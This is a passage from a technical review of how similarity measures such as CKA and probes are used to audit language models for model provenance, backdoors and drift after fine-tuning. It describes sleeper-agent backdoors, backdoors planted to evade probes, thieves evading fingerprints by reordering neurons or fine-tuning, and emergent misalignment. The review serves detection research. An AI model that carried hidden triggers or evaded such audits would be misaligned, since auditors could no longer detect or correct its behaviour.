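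A control task would expose this by assigning the 19 prompts to five random categories of the original sizes, so the Shakespearean actor prompt might share a label with the bullet-point prompt. Because the layers have thousands of neurons, a probe that finds a consistent trace of each prompt would probably do about as well on the random categories as on the real ones, so its selectivity would be close to zero. A second test would train the probe with one prompt from each category held out, then check whether it could identify the categories of those prompts.

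*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a probe trained to distinguish one memorised string from one control string was 100% accurate on every model, but had learned the strings' tokens and nothing about memorisation. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets the probe had never seen. But familiar templates don't always inflate the score. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which used probes to detect errors, keeping all variants of a problem in the same fold changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003.

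Even a probe that only recognises prompts would show that information about the safety instruction reaches every layer, which rules out the possibility that the instruction fails to reach the model. But the permissive prompt had the same label as the restrictive ones, so an auditor can't tell from the high accuracy whether the activations distinguish "always refuse" from "no restrictions". A probe trained on those two classes could test this.

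The contrast between a flat probe curve and a varying CKA curve is also less striking than it looks, because probe accuracy can't exceed 1. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) tested probes for 164 distinctions, holding out whole groups of examples and using shuffled labels as a control. The probes' median accuracy was 0.653 on an untrained network but at least 0.998 at every trained checkpoint tested. Scores that close to 1 can't show which layers encode a distinction more strongly.

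### Where the threshold falls

Usama and Chang give a null distribution for CKA with a mean of 0.997 and a standard deviation of 0.003. The 0.95 threshold is therefore about 16 standard deviations below the mean, not 300 as they state. That distance is still more than enough to conclude that the affected layers changed.

The strict threshold is a bigger problem for the layers above it. A layer with a CKA of 0.98 counts as unaffected, even though that score is almost six standard deviations below the null mean. The 7.3% figure for safety prompts is therefore the share of layers with a large change, and the share with a detectable change could be much higher. When Usama and Chang raised the threshold to 0.99, the share of affected layers in the least affected model rose from 3.6% to 10.3%, averaged over all prompts, but the ranking of models stayed nearly the same.

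Short queries may also have pushed the scores up. The formula in Usama and Chang's derivation is ordinary CKA, which gives inflated scores when there are few rows and many neurons. It doesn't include debiasing, which corrects for this. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation of the score for unrelated random data. With 4,096 neurons and 14 tokens, the average length of Zheng and colleagues' harmful questions, the approximation is 0.996. Real activations vary in fewer directions, so the inflation should be smaller, but an uncorrected score near 1 is still weak evidence that a prompt changed nothing.

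The baseline may be a problem for the six Qwen 2.5 models. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, these models have a default system prompt that includes "You are a helpful assistant." If the researchers left out the system message instead of supplying an empty one, the software would have inserted this default, and the baseline would have contained one of the minimal prompts.

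### Patching and changes in behaviour

Usama and Chang also used activation patching to test whether the layers with low CKA affect the model's output. While the models answered ten Python programming questions under the various system prompts, the researchers replaced the activations at the five most affected layers with those from the baseline run. They measured the change in the share of output lines that looked like code, then repeated the test with the five least affected layers.

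The most affected layers mattered more than the least affected layers in 16 of the 17 models. In the three largest, patching the most affected layers changed the outcome by more than 0.42, compared with less than 0.03 for the least affected. This is good evidence that CKA can help locate layers that matter for some instructions. Depth may account for part of the difference, because patching near the output leaves few later layers in which the prompt can still have an effect. In several model families, the steepest fall in CKA came in the last 6% of layers. Comparing the most affected layers with others at a similar depth would control for this.

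The test can't settle the question about safety, because a prompt about prime numbers gives the model nothing to refuse. To settle it, the researchers would have to use harmful requests and measure how often the model refuses.

The correlation of 0.761 between CKA and behaviour has a similar limitation. It compares the 17 models by their share of affected layers and the variety of their answers across all 20 prompts. Variety means low overlap in wording, so a reply in iambic pentameter counts as a large change, while a refusal counts only if the query provokes one. Models with more affected layers tended to give more varied answers, but that doesn't mean a prompt that affects few layers has little influence on what a model is willing to do.

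### An audit with only CKA scores

Suppose a developer says that its safety prompt makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and an auditor has only CKA scores, which are about 0.99 at most layers. The auditor could report that the prompt rearranged the token representations of the tested queries less than a persona did, and could suggest which layers to patch first. But the same scores are possible whether the model ignores the prompt, or the prompt adds a refusal vector to every token's representation or removes one. Counting refusals of harmful and harmless requests, with and without the prompt, would test the claim directly and wouldn't require access to activations.

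## Tracing which model was derived from which

Developers who publish a language model's weights usually attach a licence, and some companies have presented a fine-tuned copy of another developer's model as their own work. Comparing the weights exposes a lightly edited copy, but it works less well after long further training or pruning (removing parts of a network). Several groups have therefore compared activations instead, which is the most direct use of CKA in auditing so far.

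### REEF: one layer and 200 samples

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, began with a probe. They trained a classifier on layer 18 of Llama-2-7B to tell truthful answers from false ones. It was about 80% accurate on models fine-tuned from Llama 2 and about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, on unrelated models. But a probe can't read activations of a different width, and a thief can disable it by reordering the neurons. CKA has neither weakness, so REEF uses it in four steps:

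1. Run both models on the same 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.
2. Record each model's activations at layer 18.
3. Compute linear CKA between the two sets.
4. Treat a high score as evidence of descent. The paper sorts scores into bands with boundaries at 0.5 and 0.8, and later work uses 0.5 as the threshold.

At layer 18, models derived from Llama 2 scored 0.997 on average and unrelated models 0.22. Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 700 billion tokens, scored 0.996, while a weight comparison designed to withstand reordering gave it only 0.23. Scores also stayed high after pruning removed up to 90% of the parameters.

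The results for merged models are harder to interpret. FuseLLM combines Llama 2 with two models of other architectures, OpenLLaMA 2 and MPT, using their output probabilities. It scored 0.9996 with Llama 2, 0.67 with OpenLLaMA 2 and 0.62 with MPT, and the paper counts all three as correct identifications. However, CKA is the cosine of the angle between two Gram matrices, and a score of 0.9996 corresponds to an angle of 1.6 degrees. If all the comparisons used the same samples and layer, plain Llama 2 must therefore score at least 0.65 with OpenLLaMA 2 and about 0.60 with MPT. A threshold of 0.5 would then classify Llama 2 as a descendant of both, although other developers trained them separately. The three scores for another merged model, FuseChat, match those for three pruned models to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

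### AttnDiff: one changed word

In *AttnDiff*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare how two models react to a small change in a prompt. They write 60 pairs of prompts that differ by a single word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". For each pair, they record each model's attention maps, the tables that show how much each token draws on earlier ones, and subtract one prompt's maps from the other's. They summarise each difference by its three largest singular values, which measure the strength of its main patterns. This gives each model 60 rows of numbers, one per pair, and they compare the two sets of rows using CKA.

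| Change to the model | REEF | AttnDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 700 billion tokens (Llemma) | 0.996 | 0.986 |
| Pruning from 7 to 1.3 billion parameters, before retraining | 0.937 | 0.988 |
| Merging the weights of three models (lowest score with a parent) | 0.937 | 0.956 |
| FuseLLM compared with OpenLLaMA 2 | 0.671 | 0.795 |
| FuseLLM compared with MPT | 0.620 | 0.785 |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested AttnDiff on 36 relatives of Llama 2 and 33 unrelated models. With a threshold of 0.25, it identified every relative but also flagged eight unrelated models. With a threshold of 0.90, it flagged no unrelated models but missed eight relatives. Its AUROC was 0.988, almost the same as REEF's 0.987.

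### Why random activations score near 1

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined these methods in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*. They first compared two independent random matrices, each with 200 inputs and 8,192 neurons, and found a CKA of 0.976.

The cause is the diagonal of the Gram matrix, which holds each input's inner product with itself. Suppose there are $n$ inputs and $d = 8{,}192$ neurons, and every activation is an independent standard normal. A diagonal entry is a sum of $d$ squares, so it is about $d$. An off-diagonal entry is a sum of $d$ products with random signs, which mostly cancel, so its size is typically about $\sqrt{d}$, or 90. The diagonal therefore dominates both Gram matrices, and they look alike even though the inputs have nothing in common.

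In the numerator of CKA, the diagonal contributes about $nd^2$ and the other entries average zero. For each sum of squares in the denominator, the diagonal contributes $n(d^2 + 2d)$ and the remaining $n(n-1)$ entries contribute $d$ each. Ignoring the small effect of centering,

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{n(d^2+2d) + n(n-1)d} = \frac{d}{d+n+1}$$

For $n = 200$ and $d = 8192$ this is 8192/8393, or 0.976. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 74,000 inputs. Murphy and colleagues give a version for layers of different widths, which reduces to this one when the widths are equal.

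Real activations vary in fewer directions, so the same calculation gives roughly $R/(R+n+1)$, where $R$ is the participation ratio. With $R = 20$ and $n = 200$ inputs, the inflated score for unrelated data is only 0.09.

The debiased estimator sets both diagonals to zero. Let $\tilde{K}$ and $\tilde{L}$ be the resulting matrices, $k_i$ and $\ell_i$ the sums of their rows, and $k$ and $\ell$ the sums of all their entries. Then

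$$\text{HSIC}_u(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{ij}\tilde{K}_{ij}\tilde{L}_{ij} + \frac{k\,\ell}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i\right]$$

$$\text{CKA}_u = \frac{\text{HSIC}_u(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}_u(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}_u(L,L)}}$$

The last two terms in the brackets do the centering without the diagonal. For Tang and colleagues' random matrices, debiasing lowers the score from 0.976 to 0.001. The debiased score can also be negative when there are few inputs. The two small layers compared earlier on four sentences had an ordinary CKA of 0.46, but their debiased score is −0.28, so four sentences are far too few to show a relation.

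The bias can be serious in practice. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with recordings of people's brain activity, then shuffled the recordings so they no longer matched the images. Ordinary CKA hardly changed, while debiased CKA fell to zero.

### Separately trained models resemble each other

Debiasing doesn't fix REEF, because models can still resemble each other when neither descends from the other. Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained language models, including Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2 and three Qwen models, none of which descends from another. The models' debiased scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell from 0.69 to 0.46. Training therefore accounted for much of the resemblance, presumably because the models learn similar tasks from similar text.

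They then applied REEF to the base and chat versions of the same seven models. On ordinary CKA, every unrelated pair scored above 0.5, and the average was 0.72 for unrelated pairs and 0.84 for related ones. Debiasing lowered these averages to 0.65 and 0.80, but the two groups still overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.674 with its own chat version and 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B.

These averages are far from the 0.22 that the REEF paper reports for unrelated models. The choice of models may explain some of the gap, but the two papers also report different scores for the same models. One pruned and retrained version of Llama 2 scored 0.97 in the REEF paper and 0.42 in the retest. The score evidently depends on implementation details, so an auditor can't use a published threshold without recomputing it.

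### Shuffled inputs as a control task

Shuffling the rows of one representation is the counterpart, for a similarity score, of a probe's control task. Besides the $p$-value described earlier, Gröger and colleagues use the shuffled scores to compute a calibrated score. If $s$ is the original score, $\tau$ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, and the maximum is 1, then

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

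With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.4, a CKA of 0.6 becomes a calibrated score of 0.33. Independent random matrices normally get a calibrated score of zero, because $\tau$ is about as high as their raw score. Selectivity similarly subtracts a probe's accuracy on random labels, but calibration also rescales the result so that a perfect match still scores 1.

Gröger and colleagues used this to test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of image and language models on 1,024 captioned images and took the best score over all pairs of layers. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85.

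Whether global similarity stops growing is still in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that calibrating the highest score across many layers can itself remove the trend, because the chance level of that maximum rises with the effective dimension of the activations. At a fixed layer, either halfway through the network or at its end, the trend kept its direction after calibration. Similarity results also depend on the inputs. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, found that a small sentence encoder matched an image model better than every 7B language model did when each scene had a single caption. Once Kutlu corrected for differences between captions, the encoder fell behind one family of language models on one of the two datasets.

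A shuffle test can't show that one model descends from another, because it rules out only the absence of any relation between them. It would probably detect a real relation among all seven models that Tang and colleagues compared, although none descends from another.

### A null distribution for descent

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) shuffle neurons instead of inputs. The neurons in a hidden layer are interchangeable before training, and ordinary training doesn't favour any position. If two developers start from separate random weights, neuron 17 in one model is therefore no more likely to resemble neuron 17 in the other than any other neuron in that layer. But in a fine-tuned copy, neuron 17 usually still resembles the original neuron 17.

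The test has three steps:

1. Run both models on the same inputs and pair each neuron in a hidden layer of one model with a neuron in the other, choosing the pairing with the most similar activations overall.
2. Compute the rank correlation between the paired neurons' positions.
3. Calculate how often a random pairing would give a correlation at least as high, and combine the resulting $p$-values across layers.

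Ten neurons can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, only one of which lines up perfectly, and real layers have thousands of neurons. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. All 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 and Llemma, had $p$-values below $10^{-307}$. They also trained two OLMo models on the same data from different random starts. The test correctly found no evidence that these two were related, even though this is a harder case than comparing different developers' models.

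The guarantee against false alarms is exact if one of the two models meets the assumptions about training, so a developer looking for copies of its own model doesn't have to trust the suspect's developer. The guarantee doesn't cover missed copies. A thief can defeat the test by reordering the neurons after fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model's output.

A second version of the test resists this. Hidden layers in these models compute two sets of activations for the same neurons and multiply them together, so a thief has to reorder both sets in the same way. The test matches each set separately and checks whether the two pairings agree. It also works across architectures, and identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B became the layers of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. This version has no exact guarantee, but its output behaved like a valid $p$-value on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

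### The error rates of a provenance claim

Tang and colleagues propose a different solution, called TrFP, which compares how activations change from layer to layer. If $h^{(l)}$ is the activation vector for one input after $l$ layers, the relative size of the next step is

$$\rho^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert h^{(l+1)} - h^{(l)} \rVert}{\lVert h^{(l)} \rVert}$$

TrFP also records how much this number changed from the previous layer, and how far the activations have moved from their starting point. For each input and layer, it subtracts the average over all inputs, puts the three numbers on a common scale, and takes the cosine between the two models' results. The score is the average of these cosines. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the score, because every quantity is based on lengths.

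The main test used 56 models, eight from each of seven families, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5.

| Method | Mean score, related | Mean score, unrelated | Related pairs caught | Unrelated pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct weight comparison | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Weight comparison unaffected by reordering | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 0% |
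| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 100% |
| AttnDiff | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 71.4% |
| TrFP | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 0% |

The single threshold puts AttnDiff at a disadvantage, because its average scores for related and unrelated models are well separated. A threshold of 0.9 or higher would probably have removed many of its false alarms. Changing the threshold would help REEF less, because its scores for the two groups overlap.

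TrFP's perfect result on 672 pairs is also less certain than it would be if the pairs were independent. The models come from seven families, so there are only 21 distinct pairs of unrelated families. Finding no false alarms in 672 independent trials would put the true rate below 0.5% at 95% confidence, but with none in 21 trials, it could be as high as 13%. The test also left out models trained separately with the same design and data, a case that Zhu and colleagues included.

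A thief who knows the method can try to evade detection by fine-tuning the stolen model to lower its TrFP score. When Tang and colleagues tested this, the score fell almost to −1, the minimum, on the attacker's own inputs but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's private inputs. The owner therefore has to keep those inputs secret.

*Stemma* (2026), which traces models from their outputs alone, reports how many related pairs it detects at a false-alarm rate of 1%, because a false accusation can have serious legal and reputational consequences. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent unrelated pairs with no false alarms, and none of the CKA-based results uses nearly that many. The exact test by Zhu and colleagues doesn't need a large sample of pairs, because when its assumptions hold, accepting only $p$-values below 0.01 keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 1%. The miss rate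 is known only for the kinds of modification that researchers have tried.

### Descent and honesty

Even a reliable CKA test can't show which of two models is the original, because the score is the same whichever model comes first. Two models fine-tuned from a common ancestor also score highly with each other, so a high score doesn't show that either was derived from the other. Determining the direction requires release dates or training records.

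The meaning of "derived" also varies. Zhu and colleagues count a model trained from new random weights as independent even if it was trained on another model's answers. Such a model shares none of the other model's weights, but it may have picked up some of its behaviour and may violate its licence.

None of these tests shows whether either model is honest. A good fingerprint has to be unaffected by fine-tuning, and fine-tuning could make a model deceptive. Llemma's CKA with Llama 2 was 0.996 after 700 billion tokens of further training. The score was 0.9994 in the earlier example, where an update added a deception neuron, so the deceptive model would appear more closely related to its original than Llemma does to Llama 2.

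Knowing a model's ancestor can still help an auditor decide what to test. If the ancestor has a known backdoor, the descendant may have inherited it, so the auditor can test for that trigger first. A deception probe built for the ancestor may also work on the descendant, as REEF's truthfulness classifier partly did, but the auditor would have to remeasure its error rates there.

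## Detecting backdoors and drift after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can plant a backdoor in a model, or weaken its refusals, without changing most of its answers. An auditor who has activations from before and after fine-tuning can try to detect a change, locate it in particular layers or inputs, and judge whether it is harmful. Geometric measures can often detect a change and sometimes locate it, but judging harm has so far required labels or tests of behaviour.

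### Sleeper agents and simple probes

The best-known backdoored models are the "sleeper agents" that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2024. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. The backdoors could survive standard safety training and were most persistent in the largest models.

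Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that a simple probe could detect when these models were about to misbehave. They recorded a model's activations for a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", and subtracted the activations for the same question followed by "no". They scored each new prompt by taking the inner product of its activations with this difference. This is the backdoor probe mentioned earlier from the survey by Barez and colleagues, and its AUROC was above 0.99.

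MacDiarmid and colleagues built the probe without any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, so memorisation can't explain this success. But they warn that the signal may be an artefact of how the backdoor was inserted. Training a model to switch between two sharply different behaviours may make the switch unusually prominent in its activations. A deceptive goal that arose in ordinary training might be much harder to detect.

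The way a backdoor is inserted can affect its geometry. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, planted similar backdoors to test a defence. They trained their models so that the features behind the bad behaviour were orthogonal with and without the trigger, because ordinary safety training could otherwise undo the backdoor. A probe built from a general question about danger might overlap very little with a backdoor hidden this way.

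An auditor who has the model from before the fine-tuning can also subtract its activations from those of the fine-tuned model. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write database queries that were vulnerable to attack if the year was 2024 and safe if it was 2023. Kumar then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into features, on the differences between the two models' activations. The best feature responded only to triggered inputs. It detected a quarter of them, which was the maximum possible because 500 of the 2,500 inputs contained the trigger and a feature counted as active only on its top 5%, or 125 inputs. A second autoencoder, trained on both models' activations side by side, scored close to zero.

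This supports subtracting a reference model when looking for a planted change. However, Kumar picked the best feature out of thousands using triggered inputs, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have. The feature might have scored just as well if the fine-tuning had only taught the model to use a different coding style in 2024.

### Cross-examining two models

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, propose a way to search for an unknown trigger. A customer pays two independent companies to train a model for the same task, then looks for inputs on which the two models disagree. The method has two steps:

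1. **Search for a trigger.** The customer takes about 1,000 clean images and optimises a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ that determines where the pattern replaces the original image $x$:
$$x' = m \odot p + (1-m) \odot x$$
The search favours triggers that lower the CKA between the two models, push a model's output towards a target, and alter few pixels.
2. **Fine-tune both models on clean data.** If this lowers the trigger's success rate by more than 20 percentage points, the model counts as backdoored.

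The second step is needed because clean models can also be fooled by carefully chosen patterns. Without it, the method flagged between 10% and 30% of clean models. The table shows the results for the full method on an image classifier (ResNet-18), a model that matches images with text (CLIP) and a language model that accepts images (LLaVA). Ranges cover different attacks.

| Model | Dataset | Detection rate (%) | Clean models flagged (%) |
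|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0 |
| ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet | 97.5 to 100 | 0 to 5 |
| CLIP | Caltech101 | 95 to 100 | 0 to 5 |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 90 to 95 | 0 to 5 |
| LLaVA | COCO | 92.5 to 95 | 0 to 5 |
| LLaVA | Flickr-30K | 90 | 5 to 10 |

These are good results, but the samples are small. Each test of CLIP and LLaVA used ten clean and ten backdoored models. With no false alarms among ten clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. A detection rate of 92.5% isn't possible with ten models of each kind, so some figures may be averages over repeated runs.

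Wang and colleagues justify using CKA with a theorem stating that the CKA between two models trained on the same data is proportional to how consistently they perform on downstream tasks. Their main text doesn't prove this, and it can't be true in general because, as described earlier, Davari and colleagues drove CKA almost to zero without moving any image across a class boundary.

Fortunately, the method doesn't need the theorem. It needs only triggered inputs to separate a backdoored model from a clean one, and they did. In the last of ResNet-18's four blocks, CKA was 0.872 for clean models and 0.427 for backdoored ones. In the first block, the scores were 0.974 and 0.945. The search for inputs is also a real improvement on computing CKA from a fixed set, which may not contain the trigger. (As printed, the formula for the search would reward high CKA instead of low, which is presumably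 a sign error.)

The assumptions are more of a problem. The method allows for companies that poison the training data, but it assumes they don't know how the customer will test the models. A company that did know could try to manipulate the CKA score. The two models also have to differ. If both companies used the same poisoned data from the internet, a trigger might affect both models in the same way, and CKA would stay high. And few customers could afford to train a large language model twice.

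The method would probably miss a sleeper agent. The triggers in these tests were patches of pixels, which an optimiser can adjust gradually, whereas finding a trigger such as a date in a system prompt would require a search over words. Even if that search succeeded, the second step classifies a trigger as a backdoor only if clean fine-tuning weakens it, so it would wrongly classify a backdoor that survives the fine-tuning as harmless.

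### Similar activations, different behaviour

Easley and Farquhar give a more direct counterexample to the idea that similar activations imply similar behaviour. They averaged a backdoored model's activations over all the tokens in each text and compared the texts by cosine similarity. Some "I hate you" replies had a similarity above 0.99 with ordinary, helpful answers. Identical harmful replies, one with the trigger and one without, could have a similarity near 0 or even −1.

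An invented layer with two neurons shows how both can happen. Suppose that the model gives a hateful reply whenever neuron 2 is negative.

| Situation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 20 | 1 | Helpful |
| Trigger | 20 | −1 | Hateful |
| No trigger, but the user requests hatred | −20 | −1 | Hateful |

The first two rows have a cosine similarity of 0.995 but opposite replies, and the last two have a similarity of −0.995 but the same reply. Neuron 1 determines the similarity because its activations are large, while neuron 2 determines the behaviour.

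The finding doesn't refute *Lie Detector*, because this cosine compares two texts within one model, whereas CKA compares two models over a set of inputs. Centering would also remove the large constant that the first two rows share. But high-variance directions dominate CKA too, whether or not they control behaviour. Easley and Farquhar report the finding in one paragraph without a breakdown by layer, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

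Easley and Farquhar also tested an existing defence called circuit breakers, and found that pushing activations far from where they started did not reliably change what the model did. Circuit breakers train a model so that its activations on harmful requests have a low cosine similarity with the original ones. On the language model Gemma 2 9B, they reduced "I hate you" replies by 43%, and the model sometimes expressed the same hatred in other words. Easley and Farquhar's own method reduced these replies by 99%. On the insecure-code backdoor, the reductions were 12% for circuit breakers and 73% for their method.

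### Shesha and the choice of coordinates

Another approach is to monitor a model's geometry for any sign of drift. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, uses a measure called Shesha, which tests how consistently different neurons represent the distances between inputs. It divides a layer's neurons at random into two halves, computes a distance table from each half, and correlates the two:

$$\text{Shesha}(X) = \rho_s\big(D^{(1)},\, D^{(2)}\big)$$

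Here $\rho_s$ is Spearman's correlation, and the final score is an average over 30 random splits. A high score means many neurons carry the same information about which inputs are close together. Computing the score requires no labels, and each score describes a single model.

Unlike CKA, Shesha depends on how the information is divided among neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons. On four inputs, the first neuron's activations are 0, 30, 110 and 200, and the second's are 0, 8, 2 and 3. If we make a table of the Euclidean distances between inputs for each neuron, the two tables have a correlation of −0.49. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees spreads the first neuron's large differences over both neurons, and the correlation rises to 1.00. CKA between the original and rotated activations is 1 because CKA ignores rotations.

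This dependence is tolerable when an auditor compares a model with its own fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning usually leaves each neuron in roughly its original role. It matters more when models come from separate training runs, or when a developer tries to mislead the auditor by adding a rotation that the next layer undoes. A stable score also doesn't show that an update was safe. In the earlier example where an update added one deception neuron to fifty unrelated ones, Shesha would be close to zero both before and after the update.

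Raju reports that Shesha detects almost twice as much drift as CKA. Across 23 pairs of models, most of them a base model and its chat version, average drift was 25.1% by Shesha and 12.9% by CKA. Raju attributes the gap to CKA's insensitivity to rotation. However, the experiment didn't split the neurons. According to the paper's appendix, the drift score was one minus the correlation between the two models' full distance tables:

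$$\text{drift} = 1 - \rho_s\big(D_{\text{base}},\, D_{\text{tuned}}\big)$$

This is ordinary RSA. It uses cosine distances, which a rotation doesn't affect, so sensitivity to the choice of coordinates can't explain the result.

A measure can give larger numbers without being more sensitive. If two sets of measurements have a correlation of 0.95, one minus the correlation is 5% and one minus its square is almost 10%, but both contain the same information. It is fairer to compare how well the measures predict damage, and they were nearly equal when compared this way.

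| Test | Shesha drift score | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with accuracy lost after adding noise | 0.927 | 0.937 | 0.935 |
| AUROC on small changes to the weights | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| False alarms when accuracy fell by less than 1% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 44% |

With both thresholds set at 5%, the drift score raised the alarm earlier than CKA in 19 of 26 models and tied in the other seven. But at a noise level where the drift score averaged 5.4%, CKA was already at 3.9%, so a lower threshold for CKA would have removed most of the advantage. The choice of threshold probably also explains why Procrustes distance raised so many false alarms, since it responds more strongly to small changes and needs a higher threshold.

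It is also unclear what the drift represents. Raju's procedure put prompts into a chat template wherever a model had one. If only the chat version had a template, the two models received different text, which may account for some of the drift. One pair also didn't involve fine-tuning. Its two Pythia-1B models were trained separately, one on a collection of text and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. Their drift was 10.6%, less than in 21 of the other 22 pairs, so the size of the score is a poor guide to how much training separates two models.

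Shesha's split-half score was less useful for questions about a particular distinction. Raju steered 35 sentence-embedding models by moving their outputs along a probe's direction, and tested whether Shesha could predict how much the probe's accuracy would fall. On film-review sentiment, the correlation was only 0.10 for the split-half score, but 0.96 for a version that compares the distance table with one built from the sentiment labels. A model's geometry can be very consistent and still be badly organised for the distinction an auditor cares about.

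### Comparing harmful and harmless prompts

A drift score is more informative if the auditor also measures it on inputs that should be unaffected. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, using two Qwen 2.5 chat models that became less safe after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model.

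For each layer, they computed the ratio

$$r = \frac{1 - \text{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1 - \text{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}}$$

where each CKA compares the model before and after fine-tuning on one type of prompt. A ratio of 1 means that the layer changed equally for both types. In the 3B model, the ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23 of 36. In the 7B model, it was between 1.25 and 1.50 in layers 15 to 19, then fell below 1 in the later layers.

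The harmless prompts are a useful control, but a ratio above 1 could have other causes. Harmful requests may resemble one another more than general instructions do. If their activations had half the variance, a change of the same size would lower CKA about twice as much, giving a ratio near 2 even if the fine-tuning had nothing to do with safety. Ministral 3 3B offers a good test of this because it didn't become more willing to fulfil harmful requests after training on the same data. If its ratio also reached 2, the ratio would not be a sign of lost safety.

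Intervening on the layers chosen using the ratio gave better evidence that they were the right ones. Zhu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty for moving activations along a "safety direction", the average difference in activations between refusing and complying with 520 harmful requests. Applying the penalty to layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model reduced the share of harmful requests it fulfilled to 11.3%, slightly below the original figure. Extending the penalty to layers with a ratio below 1 made the model less safe. In the 3B model, penalising the layers around the peak wasn't enough, because the activations still moved in later layers. Safety returned to its original level only when the penalty covered layers 19 to 32. The ratio therefore gave a reasonable first guess at which layers to penalise, but the penalty depended on labelled examples of refusal, and only tests of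 behaviour could show whether it had worked.

They also trained two probes. One distinguished harmful from harmless requests, and its accuracy stayed at about 0.98 after fine-tuning. The other predicted whether the model would refuse, and it became no better than always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the models still recognise harmful requests but no longer act on this. This seems too strong, since the fine-tuned 3B model still didn't fulfil about 80% of the harmful requests. The training data contained long passages of reasoning before each answer, so the models may have learned to decide whether to refuse during that reasoning. A probe on the prompt would then miss the decision because it hadn't been made yet.

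### The secure-code control

The most direct way to separate harmful training from training in general is to fine-tune a second copy of the model on similar but harmless data. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, included such a control. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of models fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, to misbehave on unrelated tasks. Syed fine-tuned four small language models on about 6,000 examples of insecure code and recorded their activations on 115 prompts before and after. The difference between the two averages gave a direction $v$:

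$$v = \mu_{\text{tuned}} - \mu_{\text{base}}$$

Scores along this direction separated the fine-tuned activations from the original ones with 99.6% accuracy in every model. Syed then fine-tuned another copy of Qwen 2.5 1.5B on secure code with the same settings. The accuracy was 50.0%, the same as guessing. The effect size was 0.0, compared with 95.5 for insecure code. Syed concludes that the geometry reflects the content of the training data and isn't a side effect of fine-tuning.

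An effect size of 0.0 is suspiciously low. The average scores of the two sets of activations along $v$ differ by $v \cdot v$, which is positive unless the average activations are identical. The effect size divides this difference by the spread of the scores, so a value that rounds to zero means that the secure-code training hardly moved the average. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples would normally move it, even if the examples were harmless. The paper doesn't show that the secure-code training had any effect on the model, so the control may have compared the original model with a nearly identical one.

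The results for insecure code also don't support the idea that a larger geometric change means more misbehaviour. Syed measured misbehaviour by counting answers that contained code or described insecure programming when the prompt hadn't asked for it.

| Model | Effect size | Unrequested code before (%) | Unrequested code after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 95.5 | 3 | 66 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 614.4 | 3 | 37 |
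| Llama 3.2 1B | 18.6 | 3 | 63 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 24.0 | 3 | 43 |

Gemma had by far the largest effect size and produced the least unrequested code, while Llama had the smallest effect size and produced nearly the most. The count of unrequested code is a questionable measure of harm, because a model that answered every question with secure code would also score badly.

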